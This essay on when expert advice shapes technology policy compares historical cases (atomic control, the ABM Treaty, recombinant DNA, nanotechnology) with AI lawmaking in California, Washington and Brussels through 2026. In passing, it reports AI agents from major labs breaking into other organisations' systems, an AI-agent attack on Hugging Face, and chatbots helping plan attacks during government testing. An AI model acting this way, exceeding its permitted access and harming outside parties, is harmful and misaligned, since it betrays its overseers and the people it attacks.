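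Defenders of expertise accept much of this. They say experts seldom cause a government to act but often determine what it does, because officials in a crisis have little time and adopt proposals that already exist. Both sides can agree that the attack on Hugging Face probably did more to make legislators care about AI than any paper had. They disagree about whether the resulting laws would be much the same if the experts had written nothing.

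### Two theories of how governments use advice

The political scientist John Kingdon developed a version of the second view in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after 247 interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. He found that problems, proposals and politics mostly develop separately, so specialists may spend years refining a proposal that no politician wants. A policy window opens when a pressing problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide, and it usually closes soon because attention moves elsewhere. Presidents, legislators and the press largely determine which problems the government takes up, while academics, civil servants and legislative staff have more influence over which solutions it considers.

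Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of *International Organization*, calls a network of recognised professionals an epistemic community if its members share four things: values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problems in their field, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy project. Governments turn to these experts when they face technical questions they don't understand, such as whether industrial chemicals threaten the ozone layer. Members gain lasting influence by taking jobs in ministries and international bodies. Haas accepts that national power limits this influence. In one study in the issue, on Anglo-American economic planning after the Second World War, expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from political fights.

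If Kingdon is right, laws passed after a crisis should resemble drafts that experts wrote before it. If Haas is right, governments with well-connected experts should act differently from governments with similar interests but no such experts, and the difference should outlast the crisis. The sceptics would expect expert proposals to survive only where they did little harm to anyone powerful.

### The atomic bomb

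Scientists proposed international control of atomic energy before politicians were interested. The physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating. In September the two leaders agreed to keep the bomb secret.

In November 1945, the science administrator Vannevar Bush gave Secretary of State James Byrnes a plan to share information and introduce inspections in stages, after which the United States would give up its atomic bombs. Byrnes had been more hawkish, but he adopted a version of the plan in December after realising that the bomb wasn't helping him in talks with the Soviets, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). This fits Kingdon's theory, since the politics had changed and Bush had a proposal ready.

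The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 went further. Consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of it. They thought inspections alone could not prevent cheating, so they wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium mines and refineries and to carry out every activity with a military use. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would gain too much if the system collapsed. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the report relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

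The financier Bernard Baruch, who had to present the plan at the United Nations, changed it considerably. He left mining and refining to private companies. He also required a survey of Soviet resources first, so the United States would learn Soviet secrets before giving up much itself. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* points out that the experts' report had avoided the question of the Security Council veto. But Baruch insisted that no state should be able to veto punishment for violations.

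Five days after Baruch's speech of 14 June, Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union that states should ban atomic weapons first and discuss enforcement later (OSTI's *international control* gives both positions). In December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked them. By 1959, the United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 10,000 nuclear warheads.

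Rivalry explains the failure better than any fault in the experts' draft. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb ten months before Baruch spoke, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning several causes would each have been enough. A scientific adviser to the French delegation was more hopeful, writing in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that a Soviet proposal of 1947 closely resembled the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that universal acceptance could probably have slowed the arms race or even prevented it. But the resemblance doesn't show that Stalin would have complied.

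The experts also wrongly believed that uranium and plutonium could be "denatured" so that nobody could use them in a bomb, and they planned to supply power stations with this material. So even if both governments had accepted the report, states might have had an easier route to a bomb than the experts intended.

### The treaty against missile defence

In the late 1950s and 1960s, American scientists and strategists argued that defences against nuclear missiles would make the arms race worse. Suppose one country wants 200 warheads to get through if it retaliates. If its rival builds a defence that stops half of all incoming warheads, the first country needs to launch 400, and the rival then has a reason to build a better defence. These experts therefore wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to give up anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems and remain vulnerable to each other's missiles.

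In January 1967, President Lyndon Johnson asked current and former science advisers and Pentagon research chiefs whether a defence against a Soviet missile attack would work and whether he should build it. They answered no to both questions. In June, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American argument that defensive weapons were a problem. In September, Johnson's administration announced a smaller system despite the advisers' answer, officially to stop Chinese missiles. At that point, people who doubted that experts could influence policy would have seemed right about both governments.

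Five years later, the two countries signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each to two sites with 100 interceptors per site. In Haas's collection, the political scientist Emanuel Adler credits the arms-control community for the treaty. Its members developed the theory, persuaded American officials of it and discussed it with Soviet scientists at private meetings for years. By the time of the negotiations, both governments had people who understood why limiting a defensive weapon might make them safer.

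*Sold Out* (Cameron, 2016) gives more weight to politics. Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted an ABM system as a bargaining chip to get limits on Soviet offensive missiles, but public support for it was collapsing. Residents around several American cities had protested against plans to put nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes, and in 1969 the Senate came within one vote of blocking the programme. According to a summary by the Carnegie Endowment (2018), Cameron's book *The Double Game* describes three presidents who struggled to reconcile their private convictions about the arms race with their public positions.

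The two accounts are compatible up to a point. Nixon could trade away missile defence only if the Soviets wanted to stop it, and the trade was easier to justify at home because respected scientists had said for years that such a defence was dangerous. However, Soviet leaders might have wanted the treaty simply because they feared that American technology was better, in which case they would have wanted it even without American theories. American experts also disagreed, and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter was a prominent supporter of missile defence. The experts probably helped determine the form of the agreement, but it is much harder to show that it depended on them.

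The treaty outlasted the crisis that produced it, as Haas would expect. But the United States withdrew in 2002, when its government wanted missile defences and feared Moscow less.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. Some worried that they might create a new disease by accident. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, and researchers largely complied.

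In February 1975, about 150 people, mostly scientists but also some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume the research. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. A low-risk experiment might need only ordinary laboratory practice, while a riskier one would need a sealed laboratory and bacteria too weak to survive outside it. They wanted to keep postponing the most dangerous work. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines based on the same principle and required the researchers it funded to follow them.

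This is the clearest success of the four cases. The scientists raised the alarm themselves, before any known accident, and the agency adopted the core of their proposal within two years. They did more than Kingdon's theory requires, since they put the problem on the agenda as well as supplying a solution.

But the people who wrote the rules also had to follow them. The lawyers at Asilomar warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents, and many participants feared that Congress would impose stricter rules if they failed to agree. Scientists later lobbied against several bills in Congress, none of which passed. The historian Susan Wright criticises them for treating the problem as one of laboratory safety and setting aside biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. A sceptic could therefore describe the participants as an interest group protecting its freedom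 to work. Even so, they temporarily gave up some of that freedom, and the rules were specific enough for NIH to relax them as evidence of safety accumulated.

### Nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined machines that would build things atom by atom, and warned that they might consume the living world if they could copy themselves. Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought the machines were impossible because the "fingers" that moved the atoms would be too big and too sticky. *Chemical & Engineering News* published an angry exchange between them on 1 December 2003. Drexler said he had never proposed what Smalley was attacking, and Smalley accused him of frightening children.

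This exchange can't explain the main US law on nanotechnology, because President George W. Bush signed the law two days later. The law authorised about $3.7 billion over four years, mostly for the kind of materials research Smalley favoured, and called for studies of social effects and of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible. Smalley had promoted federal funding since the 1990s, and his side offered Congress new products and jobs. Commentators still often blame the quarrel for the field's weak influence on policy, because it gave the public a choice between catastrophe and fantasy when many researchers were concerned with neither.

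Experts who studied a narrower danger had somewhat more influence. In 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that regulators treat very small particles as new substances, since a material that is harmless in large pieces may be toxic in tiny ones. A 2009 European law required cosmetics makers to get a safety assessment and label ingredients made of such particles. So disagreement among the most famous experts did not stop others from influencing policy on a question they could test. It is also unclear what united experts would have achieved on self-copying machines, because no accident ever made governments want a policy.

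### Poor forecasters and useful advisers

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether political experts can predict events. From the mid-1980s to 2003, he collected forecasts from 284 academics, officials, journalists and others who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question had three possible outcomes. For example, a country's defence spending could rise, fall or stay about the same. The experts gave a probability for each outcome, about 82,000 in all, and Tetlock compared these with what happened.

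Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that experts forecast political events little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended past trends. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than well-read outsiders. Events that experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time.

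Overconfidence was a large part of the problem. One standard score for forecasts adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. Someone who gives each of three outcomes a one-in-three chance always scores 0.67. An expert who puts 90% on one outcome and 5% on each of the others scores 0.015 when right but 1.715 when wrong. She has to be right about 62% of the time to do as well as someone who gives all three outcomes equal chances.

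Some people forecast well. In a US government tournament from 2011 to 2015, Tetlock's team identified "superforecasters", volunteers who consistently beat the others, mostly on questions that would be settled within a year. AI is harder to forecast over several decades. In 2022, Tetlock and colleagues asked superforecasters and AI experts for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster said 0.38% and the median expert 3%, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap. Both groups also underestimated near-term progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

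An adviser can be useful without making good forecasts. A structural engineer can identify which hospital would collapse in an earthquake even though she can't predict when the next one will come. Similarly, an AI researcher who doesn't know when superintelligence will arrive may still know that a company could falsify a particular safety test, and how to make that harder.

This defence has limits, because much policy advice is a prediction about people. Whether a treaty would reduce an arms race depends on how rival governments would respond, and Tetlock's experts answered that kind of question badly. In September 1944, Bush and the chemist James Conant advised that other countries could match the American bomb within four years. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most American intelligence and military planners, but the two scientists had judged the technology fairly well.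 Judging whether Stalin would accept international control took a different kind of knowledge. Governments should defer to experts more on whether a safeguard would work than on whether a rival state would agree to it.

### What the successes had in common

| Case | Did the experts agree? | Was a plan ready? | Who had to give something up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic control | Largely | Yes | The United States its monopoly, the Soviet Union its bomb project |
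| ABM Treaty | Partly | Yes | Both states, a costly defence that might not work |
| Recombinant DNA | On the main principle | Yes | Biologists, some time and freedom |
| Self-copying nanomachines | No | No | Nobody yet |

In the two successes, experts had a usable plan and a sympathetic official or agency with the power to carry it out. The atomic scientists briefly had both and still failed, so these advantages are not enough. The clearest difference is that the successful proposals required only sacrifices that powerful people could tolerate. This supports the sceptics' view of when experts succeed, but it does not show that the experts were irrelevant, because a government that wants an acceptable solution still needs someone to design it. NIH could have banned the new experiments or left them unregulated, but neither would have been as good as rules it could adjust to the danger.

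Zaidi and Dafoe add that technical experts need political skill, because opponents will call them naive. Oppenheimer's group wrote a plan that the US government's negotiator then rewrote. Berg's group had an advantage because it proposed rules to an agency that already funded its members and knew them well.

Four cases can't separate these conditions, and they are not a fair sample. Suppose experts make 100 proposals and governments adopt 10. If historians write about eight of the successes and only four of the failures, a reader will think experts succeed two times out of three. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) finds that most research on epistemic communities concentrates on scientists and single cases. Less famous examples look worse for experts. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* examines a network of scientists and strategists who supported nuclear cooperation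 between the United States and Russia in the 1990s. Many of the cooperation programmes eventually faltered, and people have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests.

A better test would start from a list of proposals compiled before anyone knew their outcomes, then compare countries that had an active expert community with similar countries that did not. Haas and his colleagues tried comparisons of this kind where they could. Such comparisons are difficult for the atomic bomb or superintelligence, because only a few states can build either and each state's decisions affect the others.

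### How AI differs

NIH could enforce its guidelines because it paid for the research. Brundage and Bryson pointed out in 2016 that US government money had also supported the graduate research of Google's founders and the work that led to Apple's assistant Siri. Frontier developers now get most of their money from investors and customers, so an agency can't make them follow a safety rule by threatening to withdraw grants. It needs a law, or a contract large enough that the developer wouldn't want to lose it.

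Private money also affects the experts. Most of the biologists at Asilomar worked at universities or public institutes, and the biotechnology industry had barely begun. Today, many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that a law would restrict, and may own shares in them. Their employers can also withhold evidence. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that AI was much more open than early nuclear technology, but frontier AI has since become less open, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed.

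Restraint would also cost more with AI than it did with earlier technologies. In 1946 nobody knew what civilian nuclear power would be worth, and few people outside the defence industry lost money when Nixon gave up most missile defences. AI companies already earn billions of dollars and have users in most countries. If expert proposals succeed mainly when the sacrifice is tolerable, rules on testing and incident reports should be much easier to pass than a long halt to frontier development.

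The danger from AI is also harder to see than the danger from the atomic bomb. People learned more about the bomb from photographs of Hiroshima than they could have from any report. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, and experts still disagree about whether it was an early sign of something much worse or an expensive software failure. AI experts are at least as divided over the largest risks as the nanotechnologists were.

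Finally, earlier experts had more time. Two years passed between Berg's letter and the NIH guidelines, and more than a decade between the first arguments against missile defence and the ABM Treaty. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. Experts who start building trust with officials after a crisis may therefore be too late. A draft finished before a crisis becomes more valuable, which is one reason for governments to commission work like that of California's expert panels. But the draft will also go out of date sooner, so someone has to keep revising it through the years when no politician is asking for it.

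## What AI lawmaking since 2023 shows about expert influence

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required AI companies to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut down their models. Two years later, he ordered state agencies to work out how to require both. Because the proposals changed much less than their chances of being adopted, the case is a good test of how much experts matter compared with crises, elections and lobbying.

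### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the vetoed bill, SB 1047. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and a new state board would have overseen the rules, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Developers would also have needed an independent audit every year from January 2026 and had to give the attorney general the unredacted results on request, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill.

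Newsom agreed in his veto message that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he thought the bill might hold back innovation and objected that it was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He then set up a group of experts to advise on a better framework.

TIME reports that one of the group's three leaders was the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047. Sceptics about expertise would predict roughly this, since a governor who had rejected a bill chose one of its critics to help design the alternative. But the group also consulted more than 60 other experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists those who reviewed its draft, including Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047; Arvind Narayanan, who thinks AI is a normal technology; and Markus Anderljung and Gillian Hadfield, who had each proposed ways to regulate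 frontier developers.

The final report of June 2025 favoured whistleblower protection, incident reports and independent checks of companies' claims, but did not endorse any particular bill. Scott Singer, one of its lead writers, told TIME that the report "steers clear" of the more divisive parts of SB 1047, such as the shutdown requirement.

Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the report. In July 2025, the Assembly committee added a requirement for yearly outside audits, which committee staff attributed to the experts' recommendations. The audits would start only in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow. Companies would also have to disclose whether they could shut down their models, but the bill would not require them to have that ability. The committee approved the bill nine to none despite objections from technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers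 Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

By September the bill no longer required audits. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* explains that legislators had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". The changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and took away the attorney general's power to update which companies the law covered. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby, opposed the bill, and three other business groups said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it. Anthropic supported it. The committee passed the weaker bill 12 to 1, and Newsom signed it at the end of the month. In the San Francisco Public Press, Winshell's (2025) *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* also attributes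 the weakening to industry lobbying.

Of the cases covered here, this is the best-documented link between expert advice and legislation, because committee staff recorded the reasons at the time. The experts' advice led legislators to add audits to the bill within a month of the report, but the industry had them removed less than two months later.

Another September change narrowed what companies must report. The July version would have made them report any loss of control over a model that damaged "rights in money or property". That wording would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which came within a year of the change, but the law Newsom signed may not.

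### The 2026 revival

In 2026 Newsom signed two laws that set standards for AI auditors and create a register of them, but CalMatters points out that neither law requires companies to use an auditor. In September, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, he gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend stronger rules. He asked them how to require outside evaluators, independent verification of companies' safety frameworks and a "kill switch", and how to widen incident reporting. Wiener said he was glad to see his 2024 framework "still being used to guide policy in 2026".

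Four outside experts advised the agencies. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists them:

- Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter who became the first White House chief digital officer
- Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies legal and technical ways to regulate AI
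- Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, a former acting director of the White House science office
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had been a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute

Their report brought back most of what California had dropped since 2024.

| Idea | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Expert report, June 2025 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed | Report of November 2026 |
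|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Recommended | Yearly from 2030 | Dropped | Revived, from training to release |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Left out | Companies disclose whether they have it | Dropped | Revived, with a state power to order a shutdown |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Recommended | Within 15 days | Kept, but for fewer incidents | Widened, within 48 hours |
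| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Recommended | Employees and contractors | Kept for employees who manage risk | Widened to contractors and former employees |
| What had changed | | Newsom wanted more evidence | Experts had backed outside checks | Industry had objected | AI agents had attacked other organisations |

Only incident reporting and whistleblower protection survived every stage after the veto, and legislators made both cheaper for companies to comply with before they became law. The sceptics would expect this pattern.

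The panel's support for audits and a kill switch is weak evidence of influence, because Newsom had asked how to require them. The proposed cap on recursive self-improvement is somewhat better evidence, since CalMatters does not mention such a cap in its account of his order. The panel was more cautious than some campaigners. It wanted the state to have the power to impose a cap but did not recommend using that power immediately. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page, asks the legislature to impose a cap now.

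The legislature has not yet acted on any of this. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted a bill and wanted it passed within 30 days. He could call legislators back for a special session, but he wanted their leaders to agree first. "I would love to do it. But I need a partner," he said, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). The leaders had made no public commitment by the time the old session ended on 30 November, when all pending bills expired.

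The new legislature meets for about two hours on 7 December, then breaks until 4 January, the day Xavier Becerra becomes governor. The lobbyist Chris Micheli therefore thinks a special session is unlikely, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). CalMatters reports that Becerra has promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". That promise leaves out compulsory audits, which the industry defeated in 2025, but he has also promised to work on the recommendations as a whole.

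### Why Newsom changed course

Several possible causes of Newsom's order came close together. AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill all humans", and several former colleagues agreed. Anthropic's chief executive then called for a slowdown, and Newsom issued his order the following week. Newsom also probably wants to run for president in 2028, so he has reason to respond to alarmed voters.

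Wiblin thinks the attack and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support for action in Congress. It makes little sense to credit either event alone. The order came two months after the attack but only weeks after the resignation, which might suggest the resignation mattered more to Newsom, but people might have taken less notice of Coxon if AI agents had not recently attacked several companies.

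Public opinion also favours regulation. Wiblin cites polls in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2% think it is advancing too slowly. This helps to explain why politicians want to act, but not which law they choose, because few voters can have a firm opinion on details such as whether the state or the company should pick the auditor.

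The dates of SB 813, which became California's law providing for independent verification organisations, help to separate the experts' contribution from that of the crisis. The state Senate had already passed a version by 31 votes to 7 when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) considered it on 1 July, ten days before the attack on Hugging Face. So the attack can't explain why the legislature was working on the bill, though it may have helped the bill become law. The proposal to make companies use these organisations came only afterwards. Kingdon's theory predicts this sequence.

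It is harder to know what California would have proposed in 2026 if nobody had written SB 1047. Legislators might well have thought of an off switch themselves, since it is an obvious idea after a machine runs out of control, but they would have been less likely to invent a system of licensed verifiers assigned by the state. The best test would be a state that experienced the same crisis without having seen the earlier drafts, but no such state exists. Illinois and New York have laws similar to SB 53 partly because they took ideas from it, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53.

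Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence that will help governments write better laws later. But its public reports came too late to influence Newsom's order, since California's emergency services office does not have to publish its first yearly summary of incidents until January 2027. The public learned about the 2026 attacks mainly from the companies and the victims. Politicians decided they needed another law when this evidence collection had barely started.

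### Washington and Brussels

President Biden acted faster than California. In October 2023, he signed Executive Order 14110, which told developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Presidents can issue or cancel executive orders without a vote in Congress, and Donald Trump revoked this one on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up at about the same time, but renamed it CAISI and focused it more on national security. The institute presumably survived because officials with different priorities could still use people who knew how to test AI. Experts who want their influence to outlast an administration may therefore do better to help build an agency than to get their preferred rule into an executive order, although a future president could close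 the agency too.

The European Union took longer to legislate but kept more of the proposed rules. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no special rules for general-purpose models. Members of the European Parliament added some after ChatGPT became popular. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace them with codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers such as France's Mistral. The final law kept binding duties, with stricter ones for the most capable models, but left many details to a code of practice.

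Independent experts, including Bengio, led the drafting of that code, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show they are complying with the law, but Meta refused. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, but has kept its main rules for general-purpose models. As in California, experts most clearly influenced the details, while elected politicians and national governments decided whether the rules would be binding.

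### Oxford's account of its own influence

Academics can also influence policy without drafting a law. The University of Oxford's *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance* describes the impact of its Future of Humanity Institute from 2014 to 2020. Universities submitted such accounts to a national assessment that helps determine their research funding, so Oxford had good reason to present its influence favourably.

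The file's claims about policy are modest on close reading. After Owen Cotton-Barratt testified in 2016, a House of Commons committee recommended a permanent commission on AI. After Nick Bostrom testified in 2017, a House of Lords committee recommended more funding for doctoral students in AI. A group of parliamentarians interested in AI quoted Allan Dafoe and advised the government to consider both national and international issues. None of these recommendations was a law, and the committees might have made them without hearing from Oxford, since a committee can easily find an expert who supports what it already wants.

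The file has better evidence that Oxford influenced a funder. Open Philanthropy, a US foundation, had committed about $115 million since 2015 to projects on the risks of advanced AI. Its chief executive named Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as one of the things that convinced him of the danger, and a staff member confirmed in writing that Bostrom's work had contributed to the foundation's decisions.

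That money helped create careers in AI policy. Open Philanthropy has funded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford in 2018. GovAI says people from its programmes joined organisations including Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute in 2025. This is also a self-report, and some of these people might have got similar jobs anyway. But it fits Haas's view that experts gain lasting influence by working inside governments. Anderljung of GovAI, for example, reviewed California's 2025 report. This kind of influence can take a decade to appear, and a list of a centre's successful recommendations would miss most of it.

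### Who pays the experts

The same small network of funders, companies and policy groups raises doubts about independence. In November 2026, an unusual mix of critics, including Steven Pinker and the MIRI researcher Nate Soares, signed the MisAnthropic Statement, which accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. Another signatory, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, said many AI safety groups privately agreed with the Statement but feared that signing would put relationships or future funding at risk. Hashim and colleagues report that he wrote that Anthropic had "almost, but not entirely, captured the ecosystem meant to hold it accountable".

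Some of the connections are easy to document. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead California's 2025 expert group, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and welcomed the November 2026 report in that role. Of the 18 people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, two now work for frontier developers (Cuéllar at Anthropic and Dean Ball at OpenAI) and two for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Another joined the California emergency services office, which receives companies' incident reports under SB 53. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

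None of this shows that anyone changed their advice to please a company. Few people understand frontier AI, and governments and companies both want them. An expert who recommended independent testing and then joined Anthropic may simply have chosen an employer that agreed with her. But someone who hopes for a job or a grant may hold back criticism without being asked, and this would leave no record.

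Hendrycks's evidence is hard to check because it comes from private conversations with groups he does not name. He has also advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. METR depends on Anthropic for access to its models and data, but it still publicly questioned the company's conclusion that its models had not reached an important threshold. This suggests that an evaluator can depend on a company and still criticize it publicly, though Anthropic could redact what METR published.

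The problem is more serious if a company can choose who assesses it. In November, OpenAI picked four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and promised them "deep access", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Evaluators also have an interest in the law, since compulsory audits would bring them business. *Trust but Verify* has a co-author who works at Transluce.

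The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body that would accredit evaluators and help fund them. Governments could treat policy advice similarly by paying for it themselves and publishing advisers' financial interests. California's 2026 panel was a step in this direction, because none of its four members was working for a frontier developer or an evaluator. But the members did have ties to the companies. Hadfield, for instance, had worked with Anthropic's Jack Clark on private regulators.

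### The midterms and the president's veto

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but by Wiblin's count they are 11 votes short of overriding a veto in the Senate and up to 40 short in the House. They would have to persuade a quarter of Senate Republicans and about a fifth of House Republicans. A few seats either way would make little difference.

Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the election's swing against Republicans. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million for candidates who opposed strict AI rules. The Democrats still won, but the money may have made some candidates more careful about what they promised.

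The new Congress will include Wiener, who won Nancy Pelosi's old seat and has promised to introduce an AI safety bill. Senator Maggie Hassan, who is due to chair the homeland security committee, says one of its first hearings will examine risks from AI. She had asked government investigators to test four popular chatbots, and they got each one to help plan an attack in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. Experts can also affect policy this way, by giving a politician evidence on a danger she already wants to address.

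Even the Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 53, now wants Congress to set AI safety standards, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). It may have changed its mind about the risks, but one federal standard could also suit companies better than several stricter state laws, so a federal law's wording on state powers will matter a great deal.

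### Whether laws can still come in time

The journalist Kelsey Piper writes that some people in the San Francisco Bay Area who worry about AI have given up on legislation, because they now expect recursive self-improvement too soon for Congress or a treaty to act in time. That leaves them trying to persuade the companies to slow down voluntarily, which she calls "a terrible plan". Hashim also thinks it would be a mistake to give up on legislation just as momentum is building, and considers the states the best hope for quick action.

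In California, a bill that passes with an ordinary majority in the spring of 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. That would be too late for those who expect RSI as early as the summer of 2027. But a bill that passes with two-thirds of both houses can take effect as soon as the governor signs it. In the Senate that means 27 of 40 votes. SB 813 received 31, though it required far less of companies than a cap on RSI would. Those who have given up may therefore be right that the normal timetable is too slow, but a bill with two-thirds support might still take effect in time.

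Congress can also act quickly. In March 2020, it passed more than $2 trillion in emergency spending about a week after senators introduced the main proposal. But the president supported that bill, and most legislators could see the emergency for themselves.

Wiblin thinks Congress could already pass popular measures such as whistleblower protection, incident reports and perhaps a kill switch, all of which California has been debating since 2024. He thinks a stronger law would probably need another shock, but he wants experts to draft stronger laws now, while they have time to get them right.

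He expects the politics to be very different after the next crisis. Angry voters may want the government to interfere with AI companies, and many legislators will know little about AI. A long technical bill might then lose to a simple demand, which he guesses will be to ban superintelligence. To be useful at that point, experts would need a draft that they can explain to the public in a sentence, with a definition of superintelligence that a court could apply.
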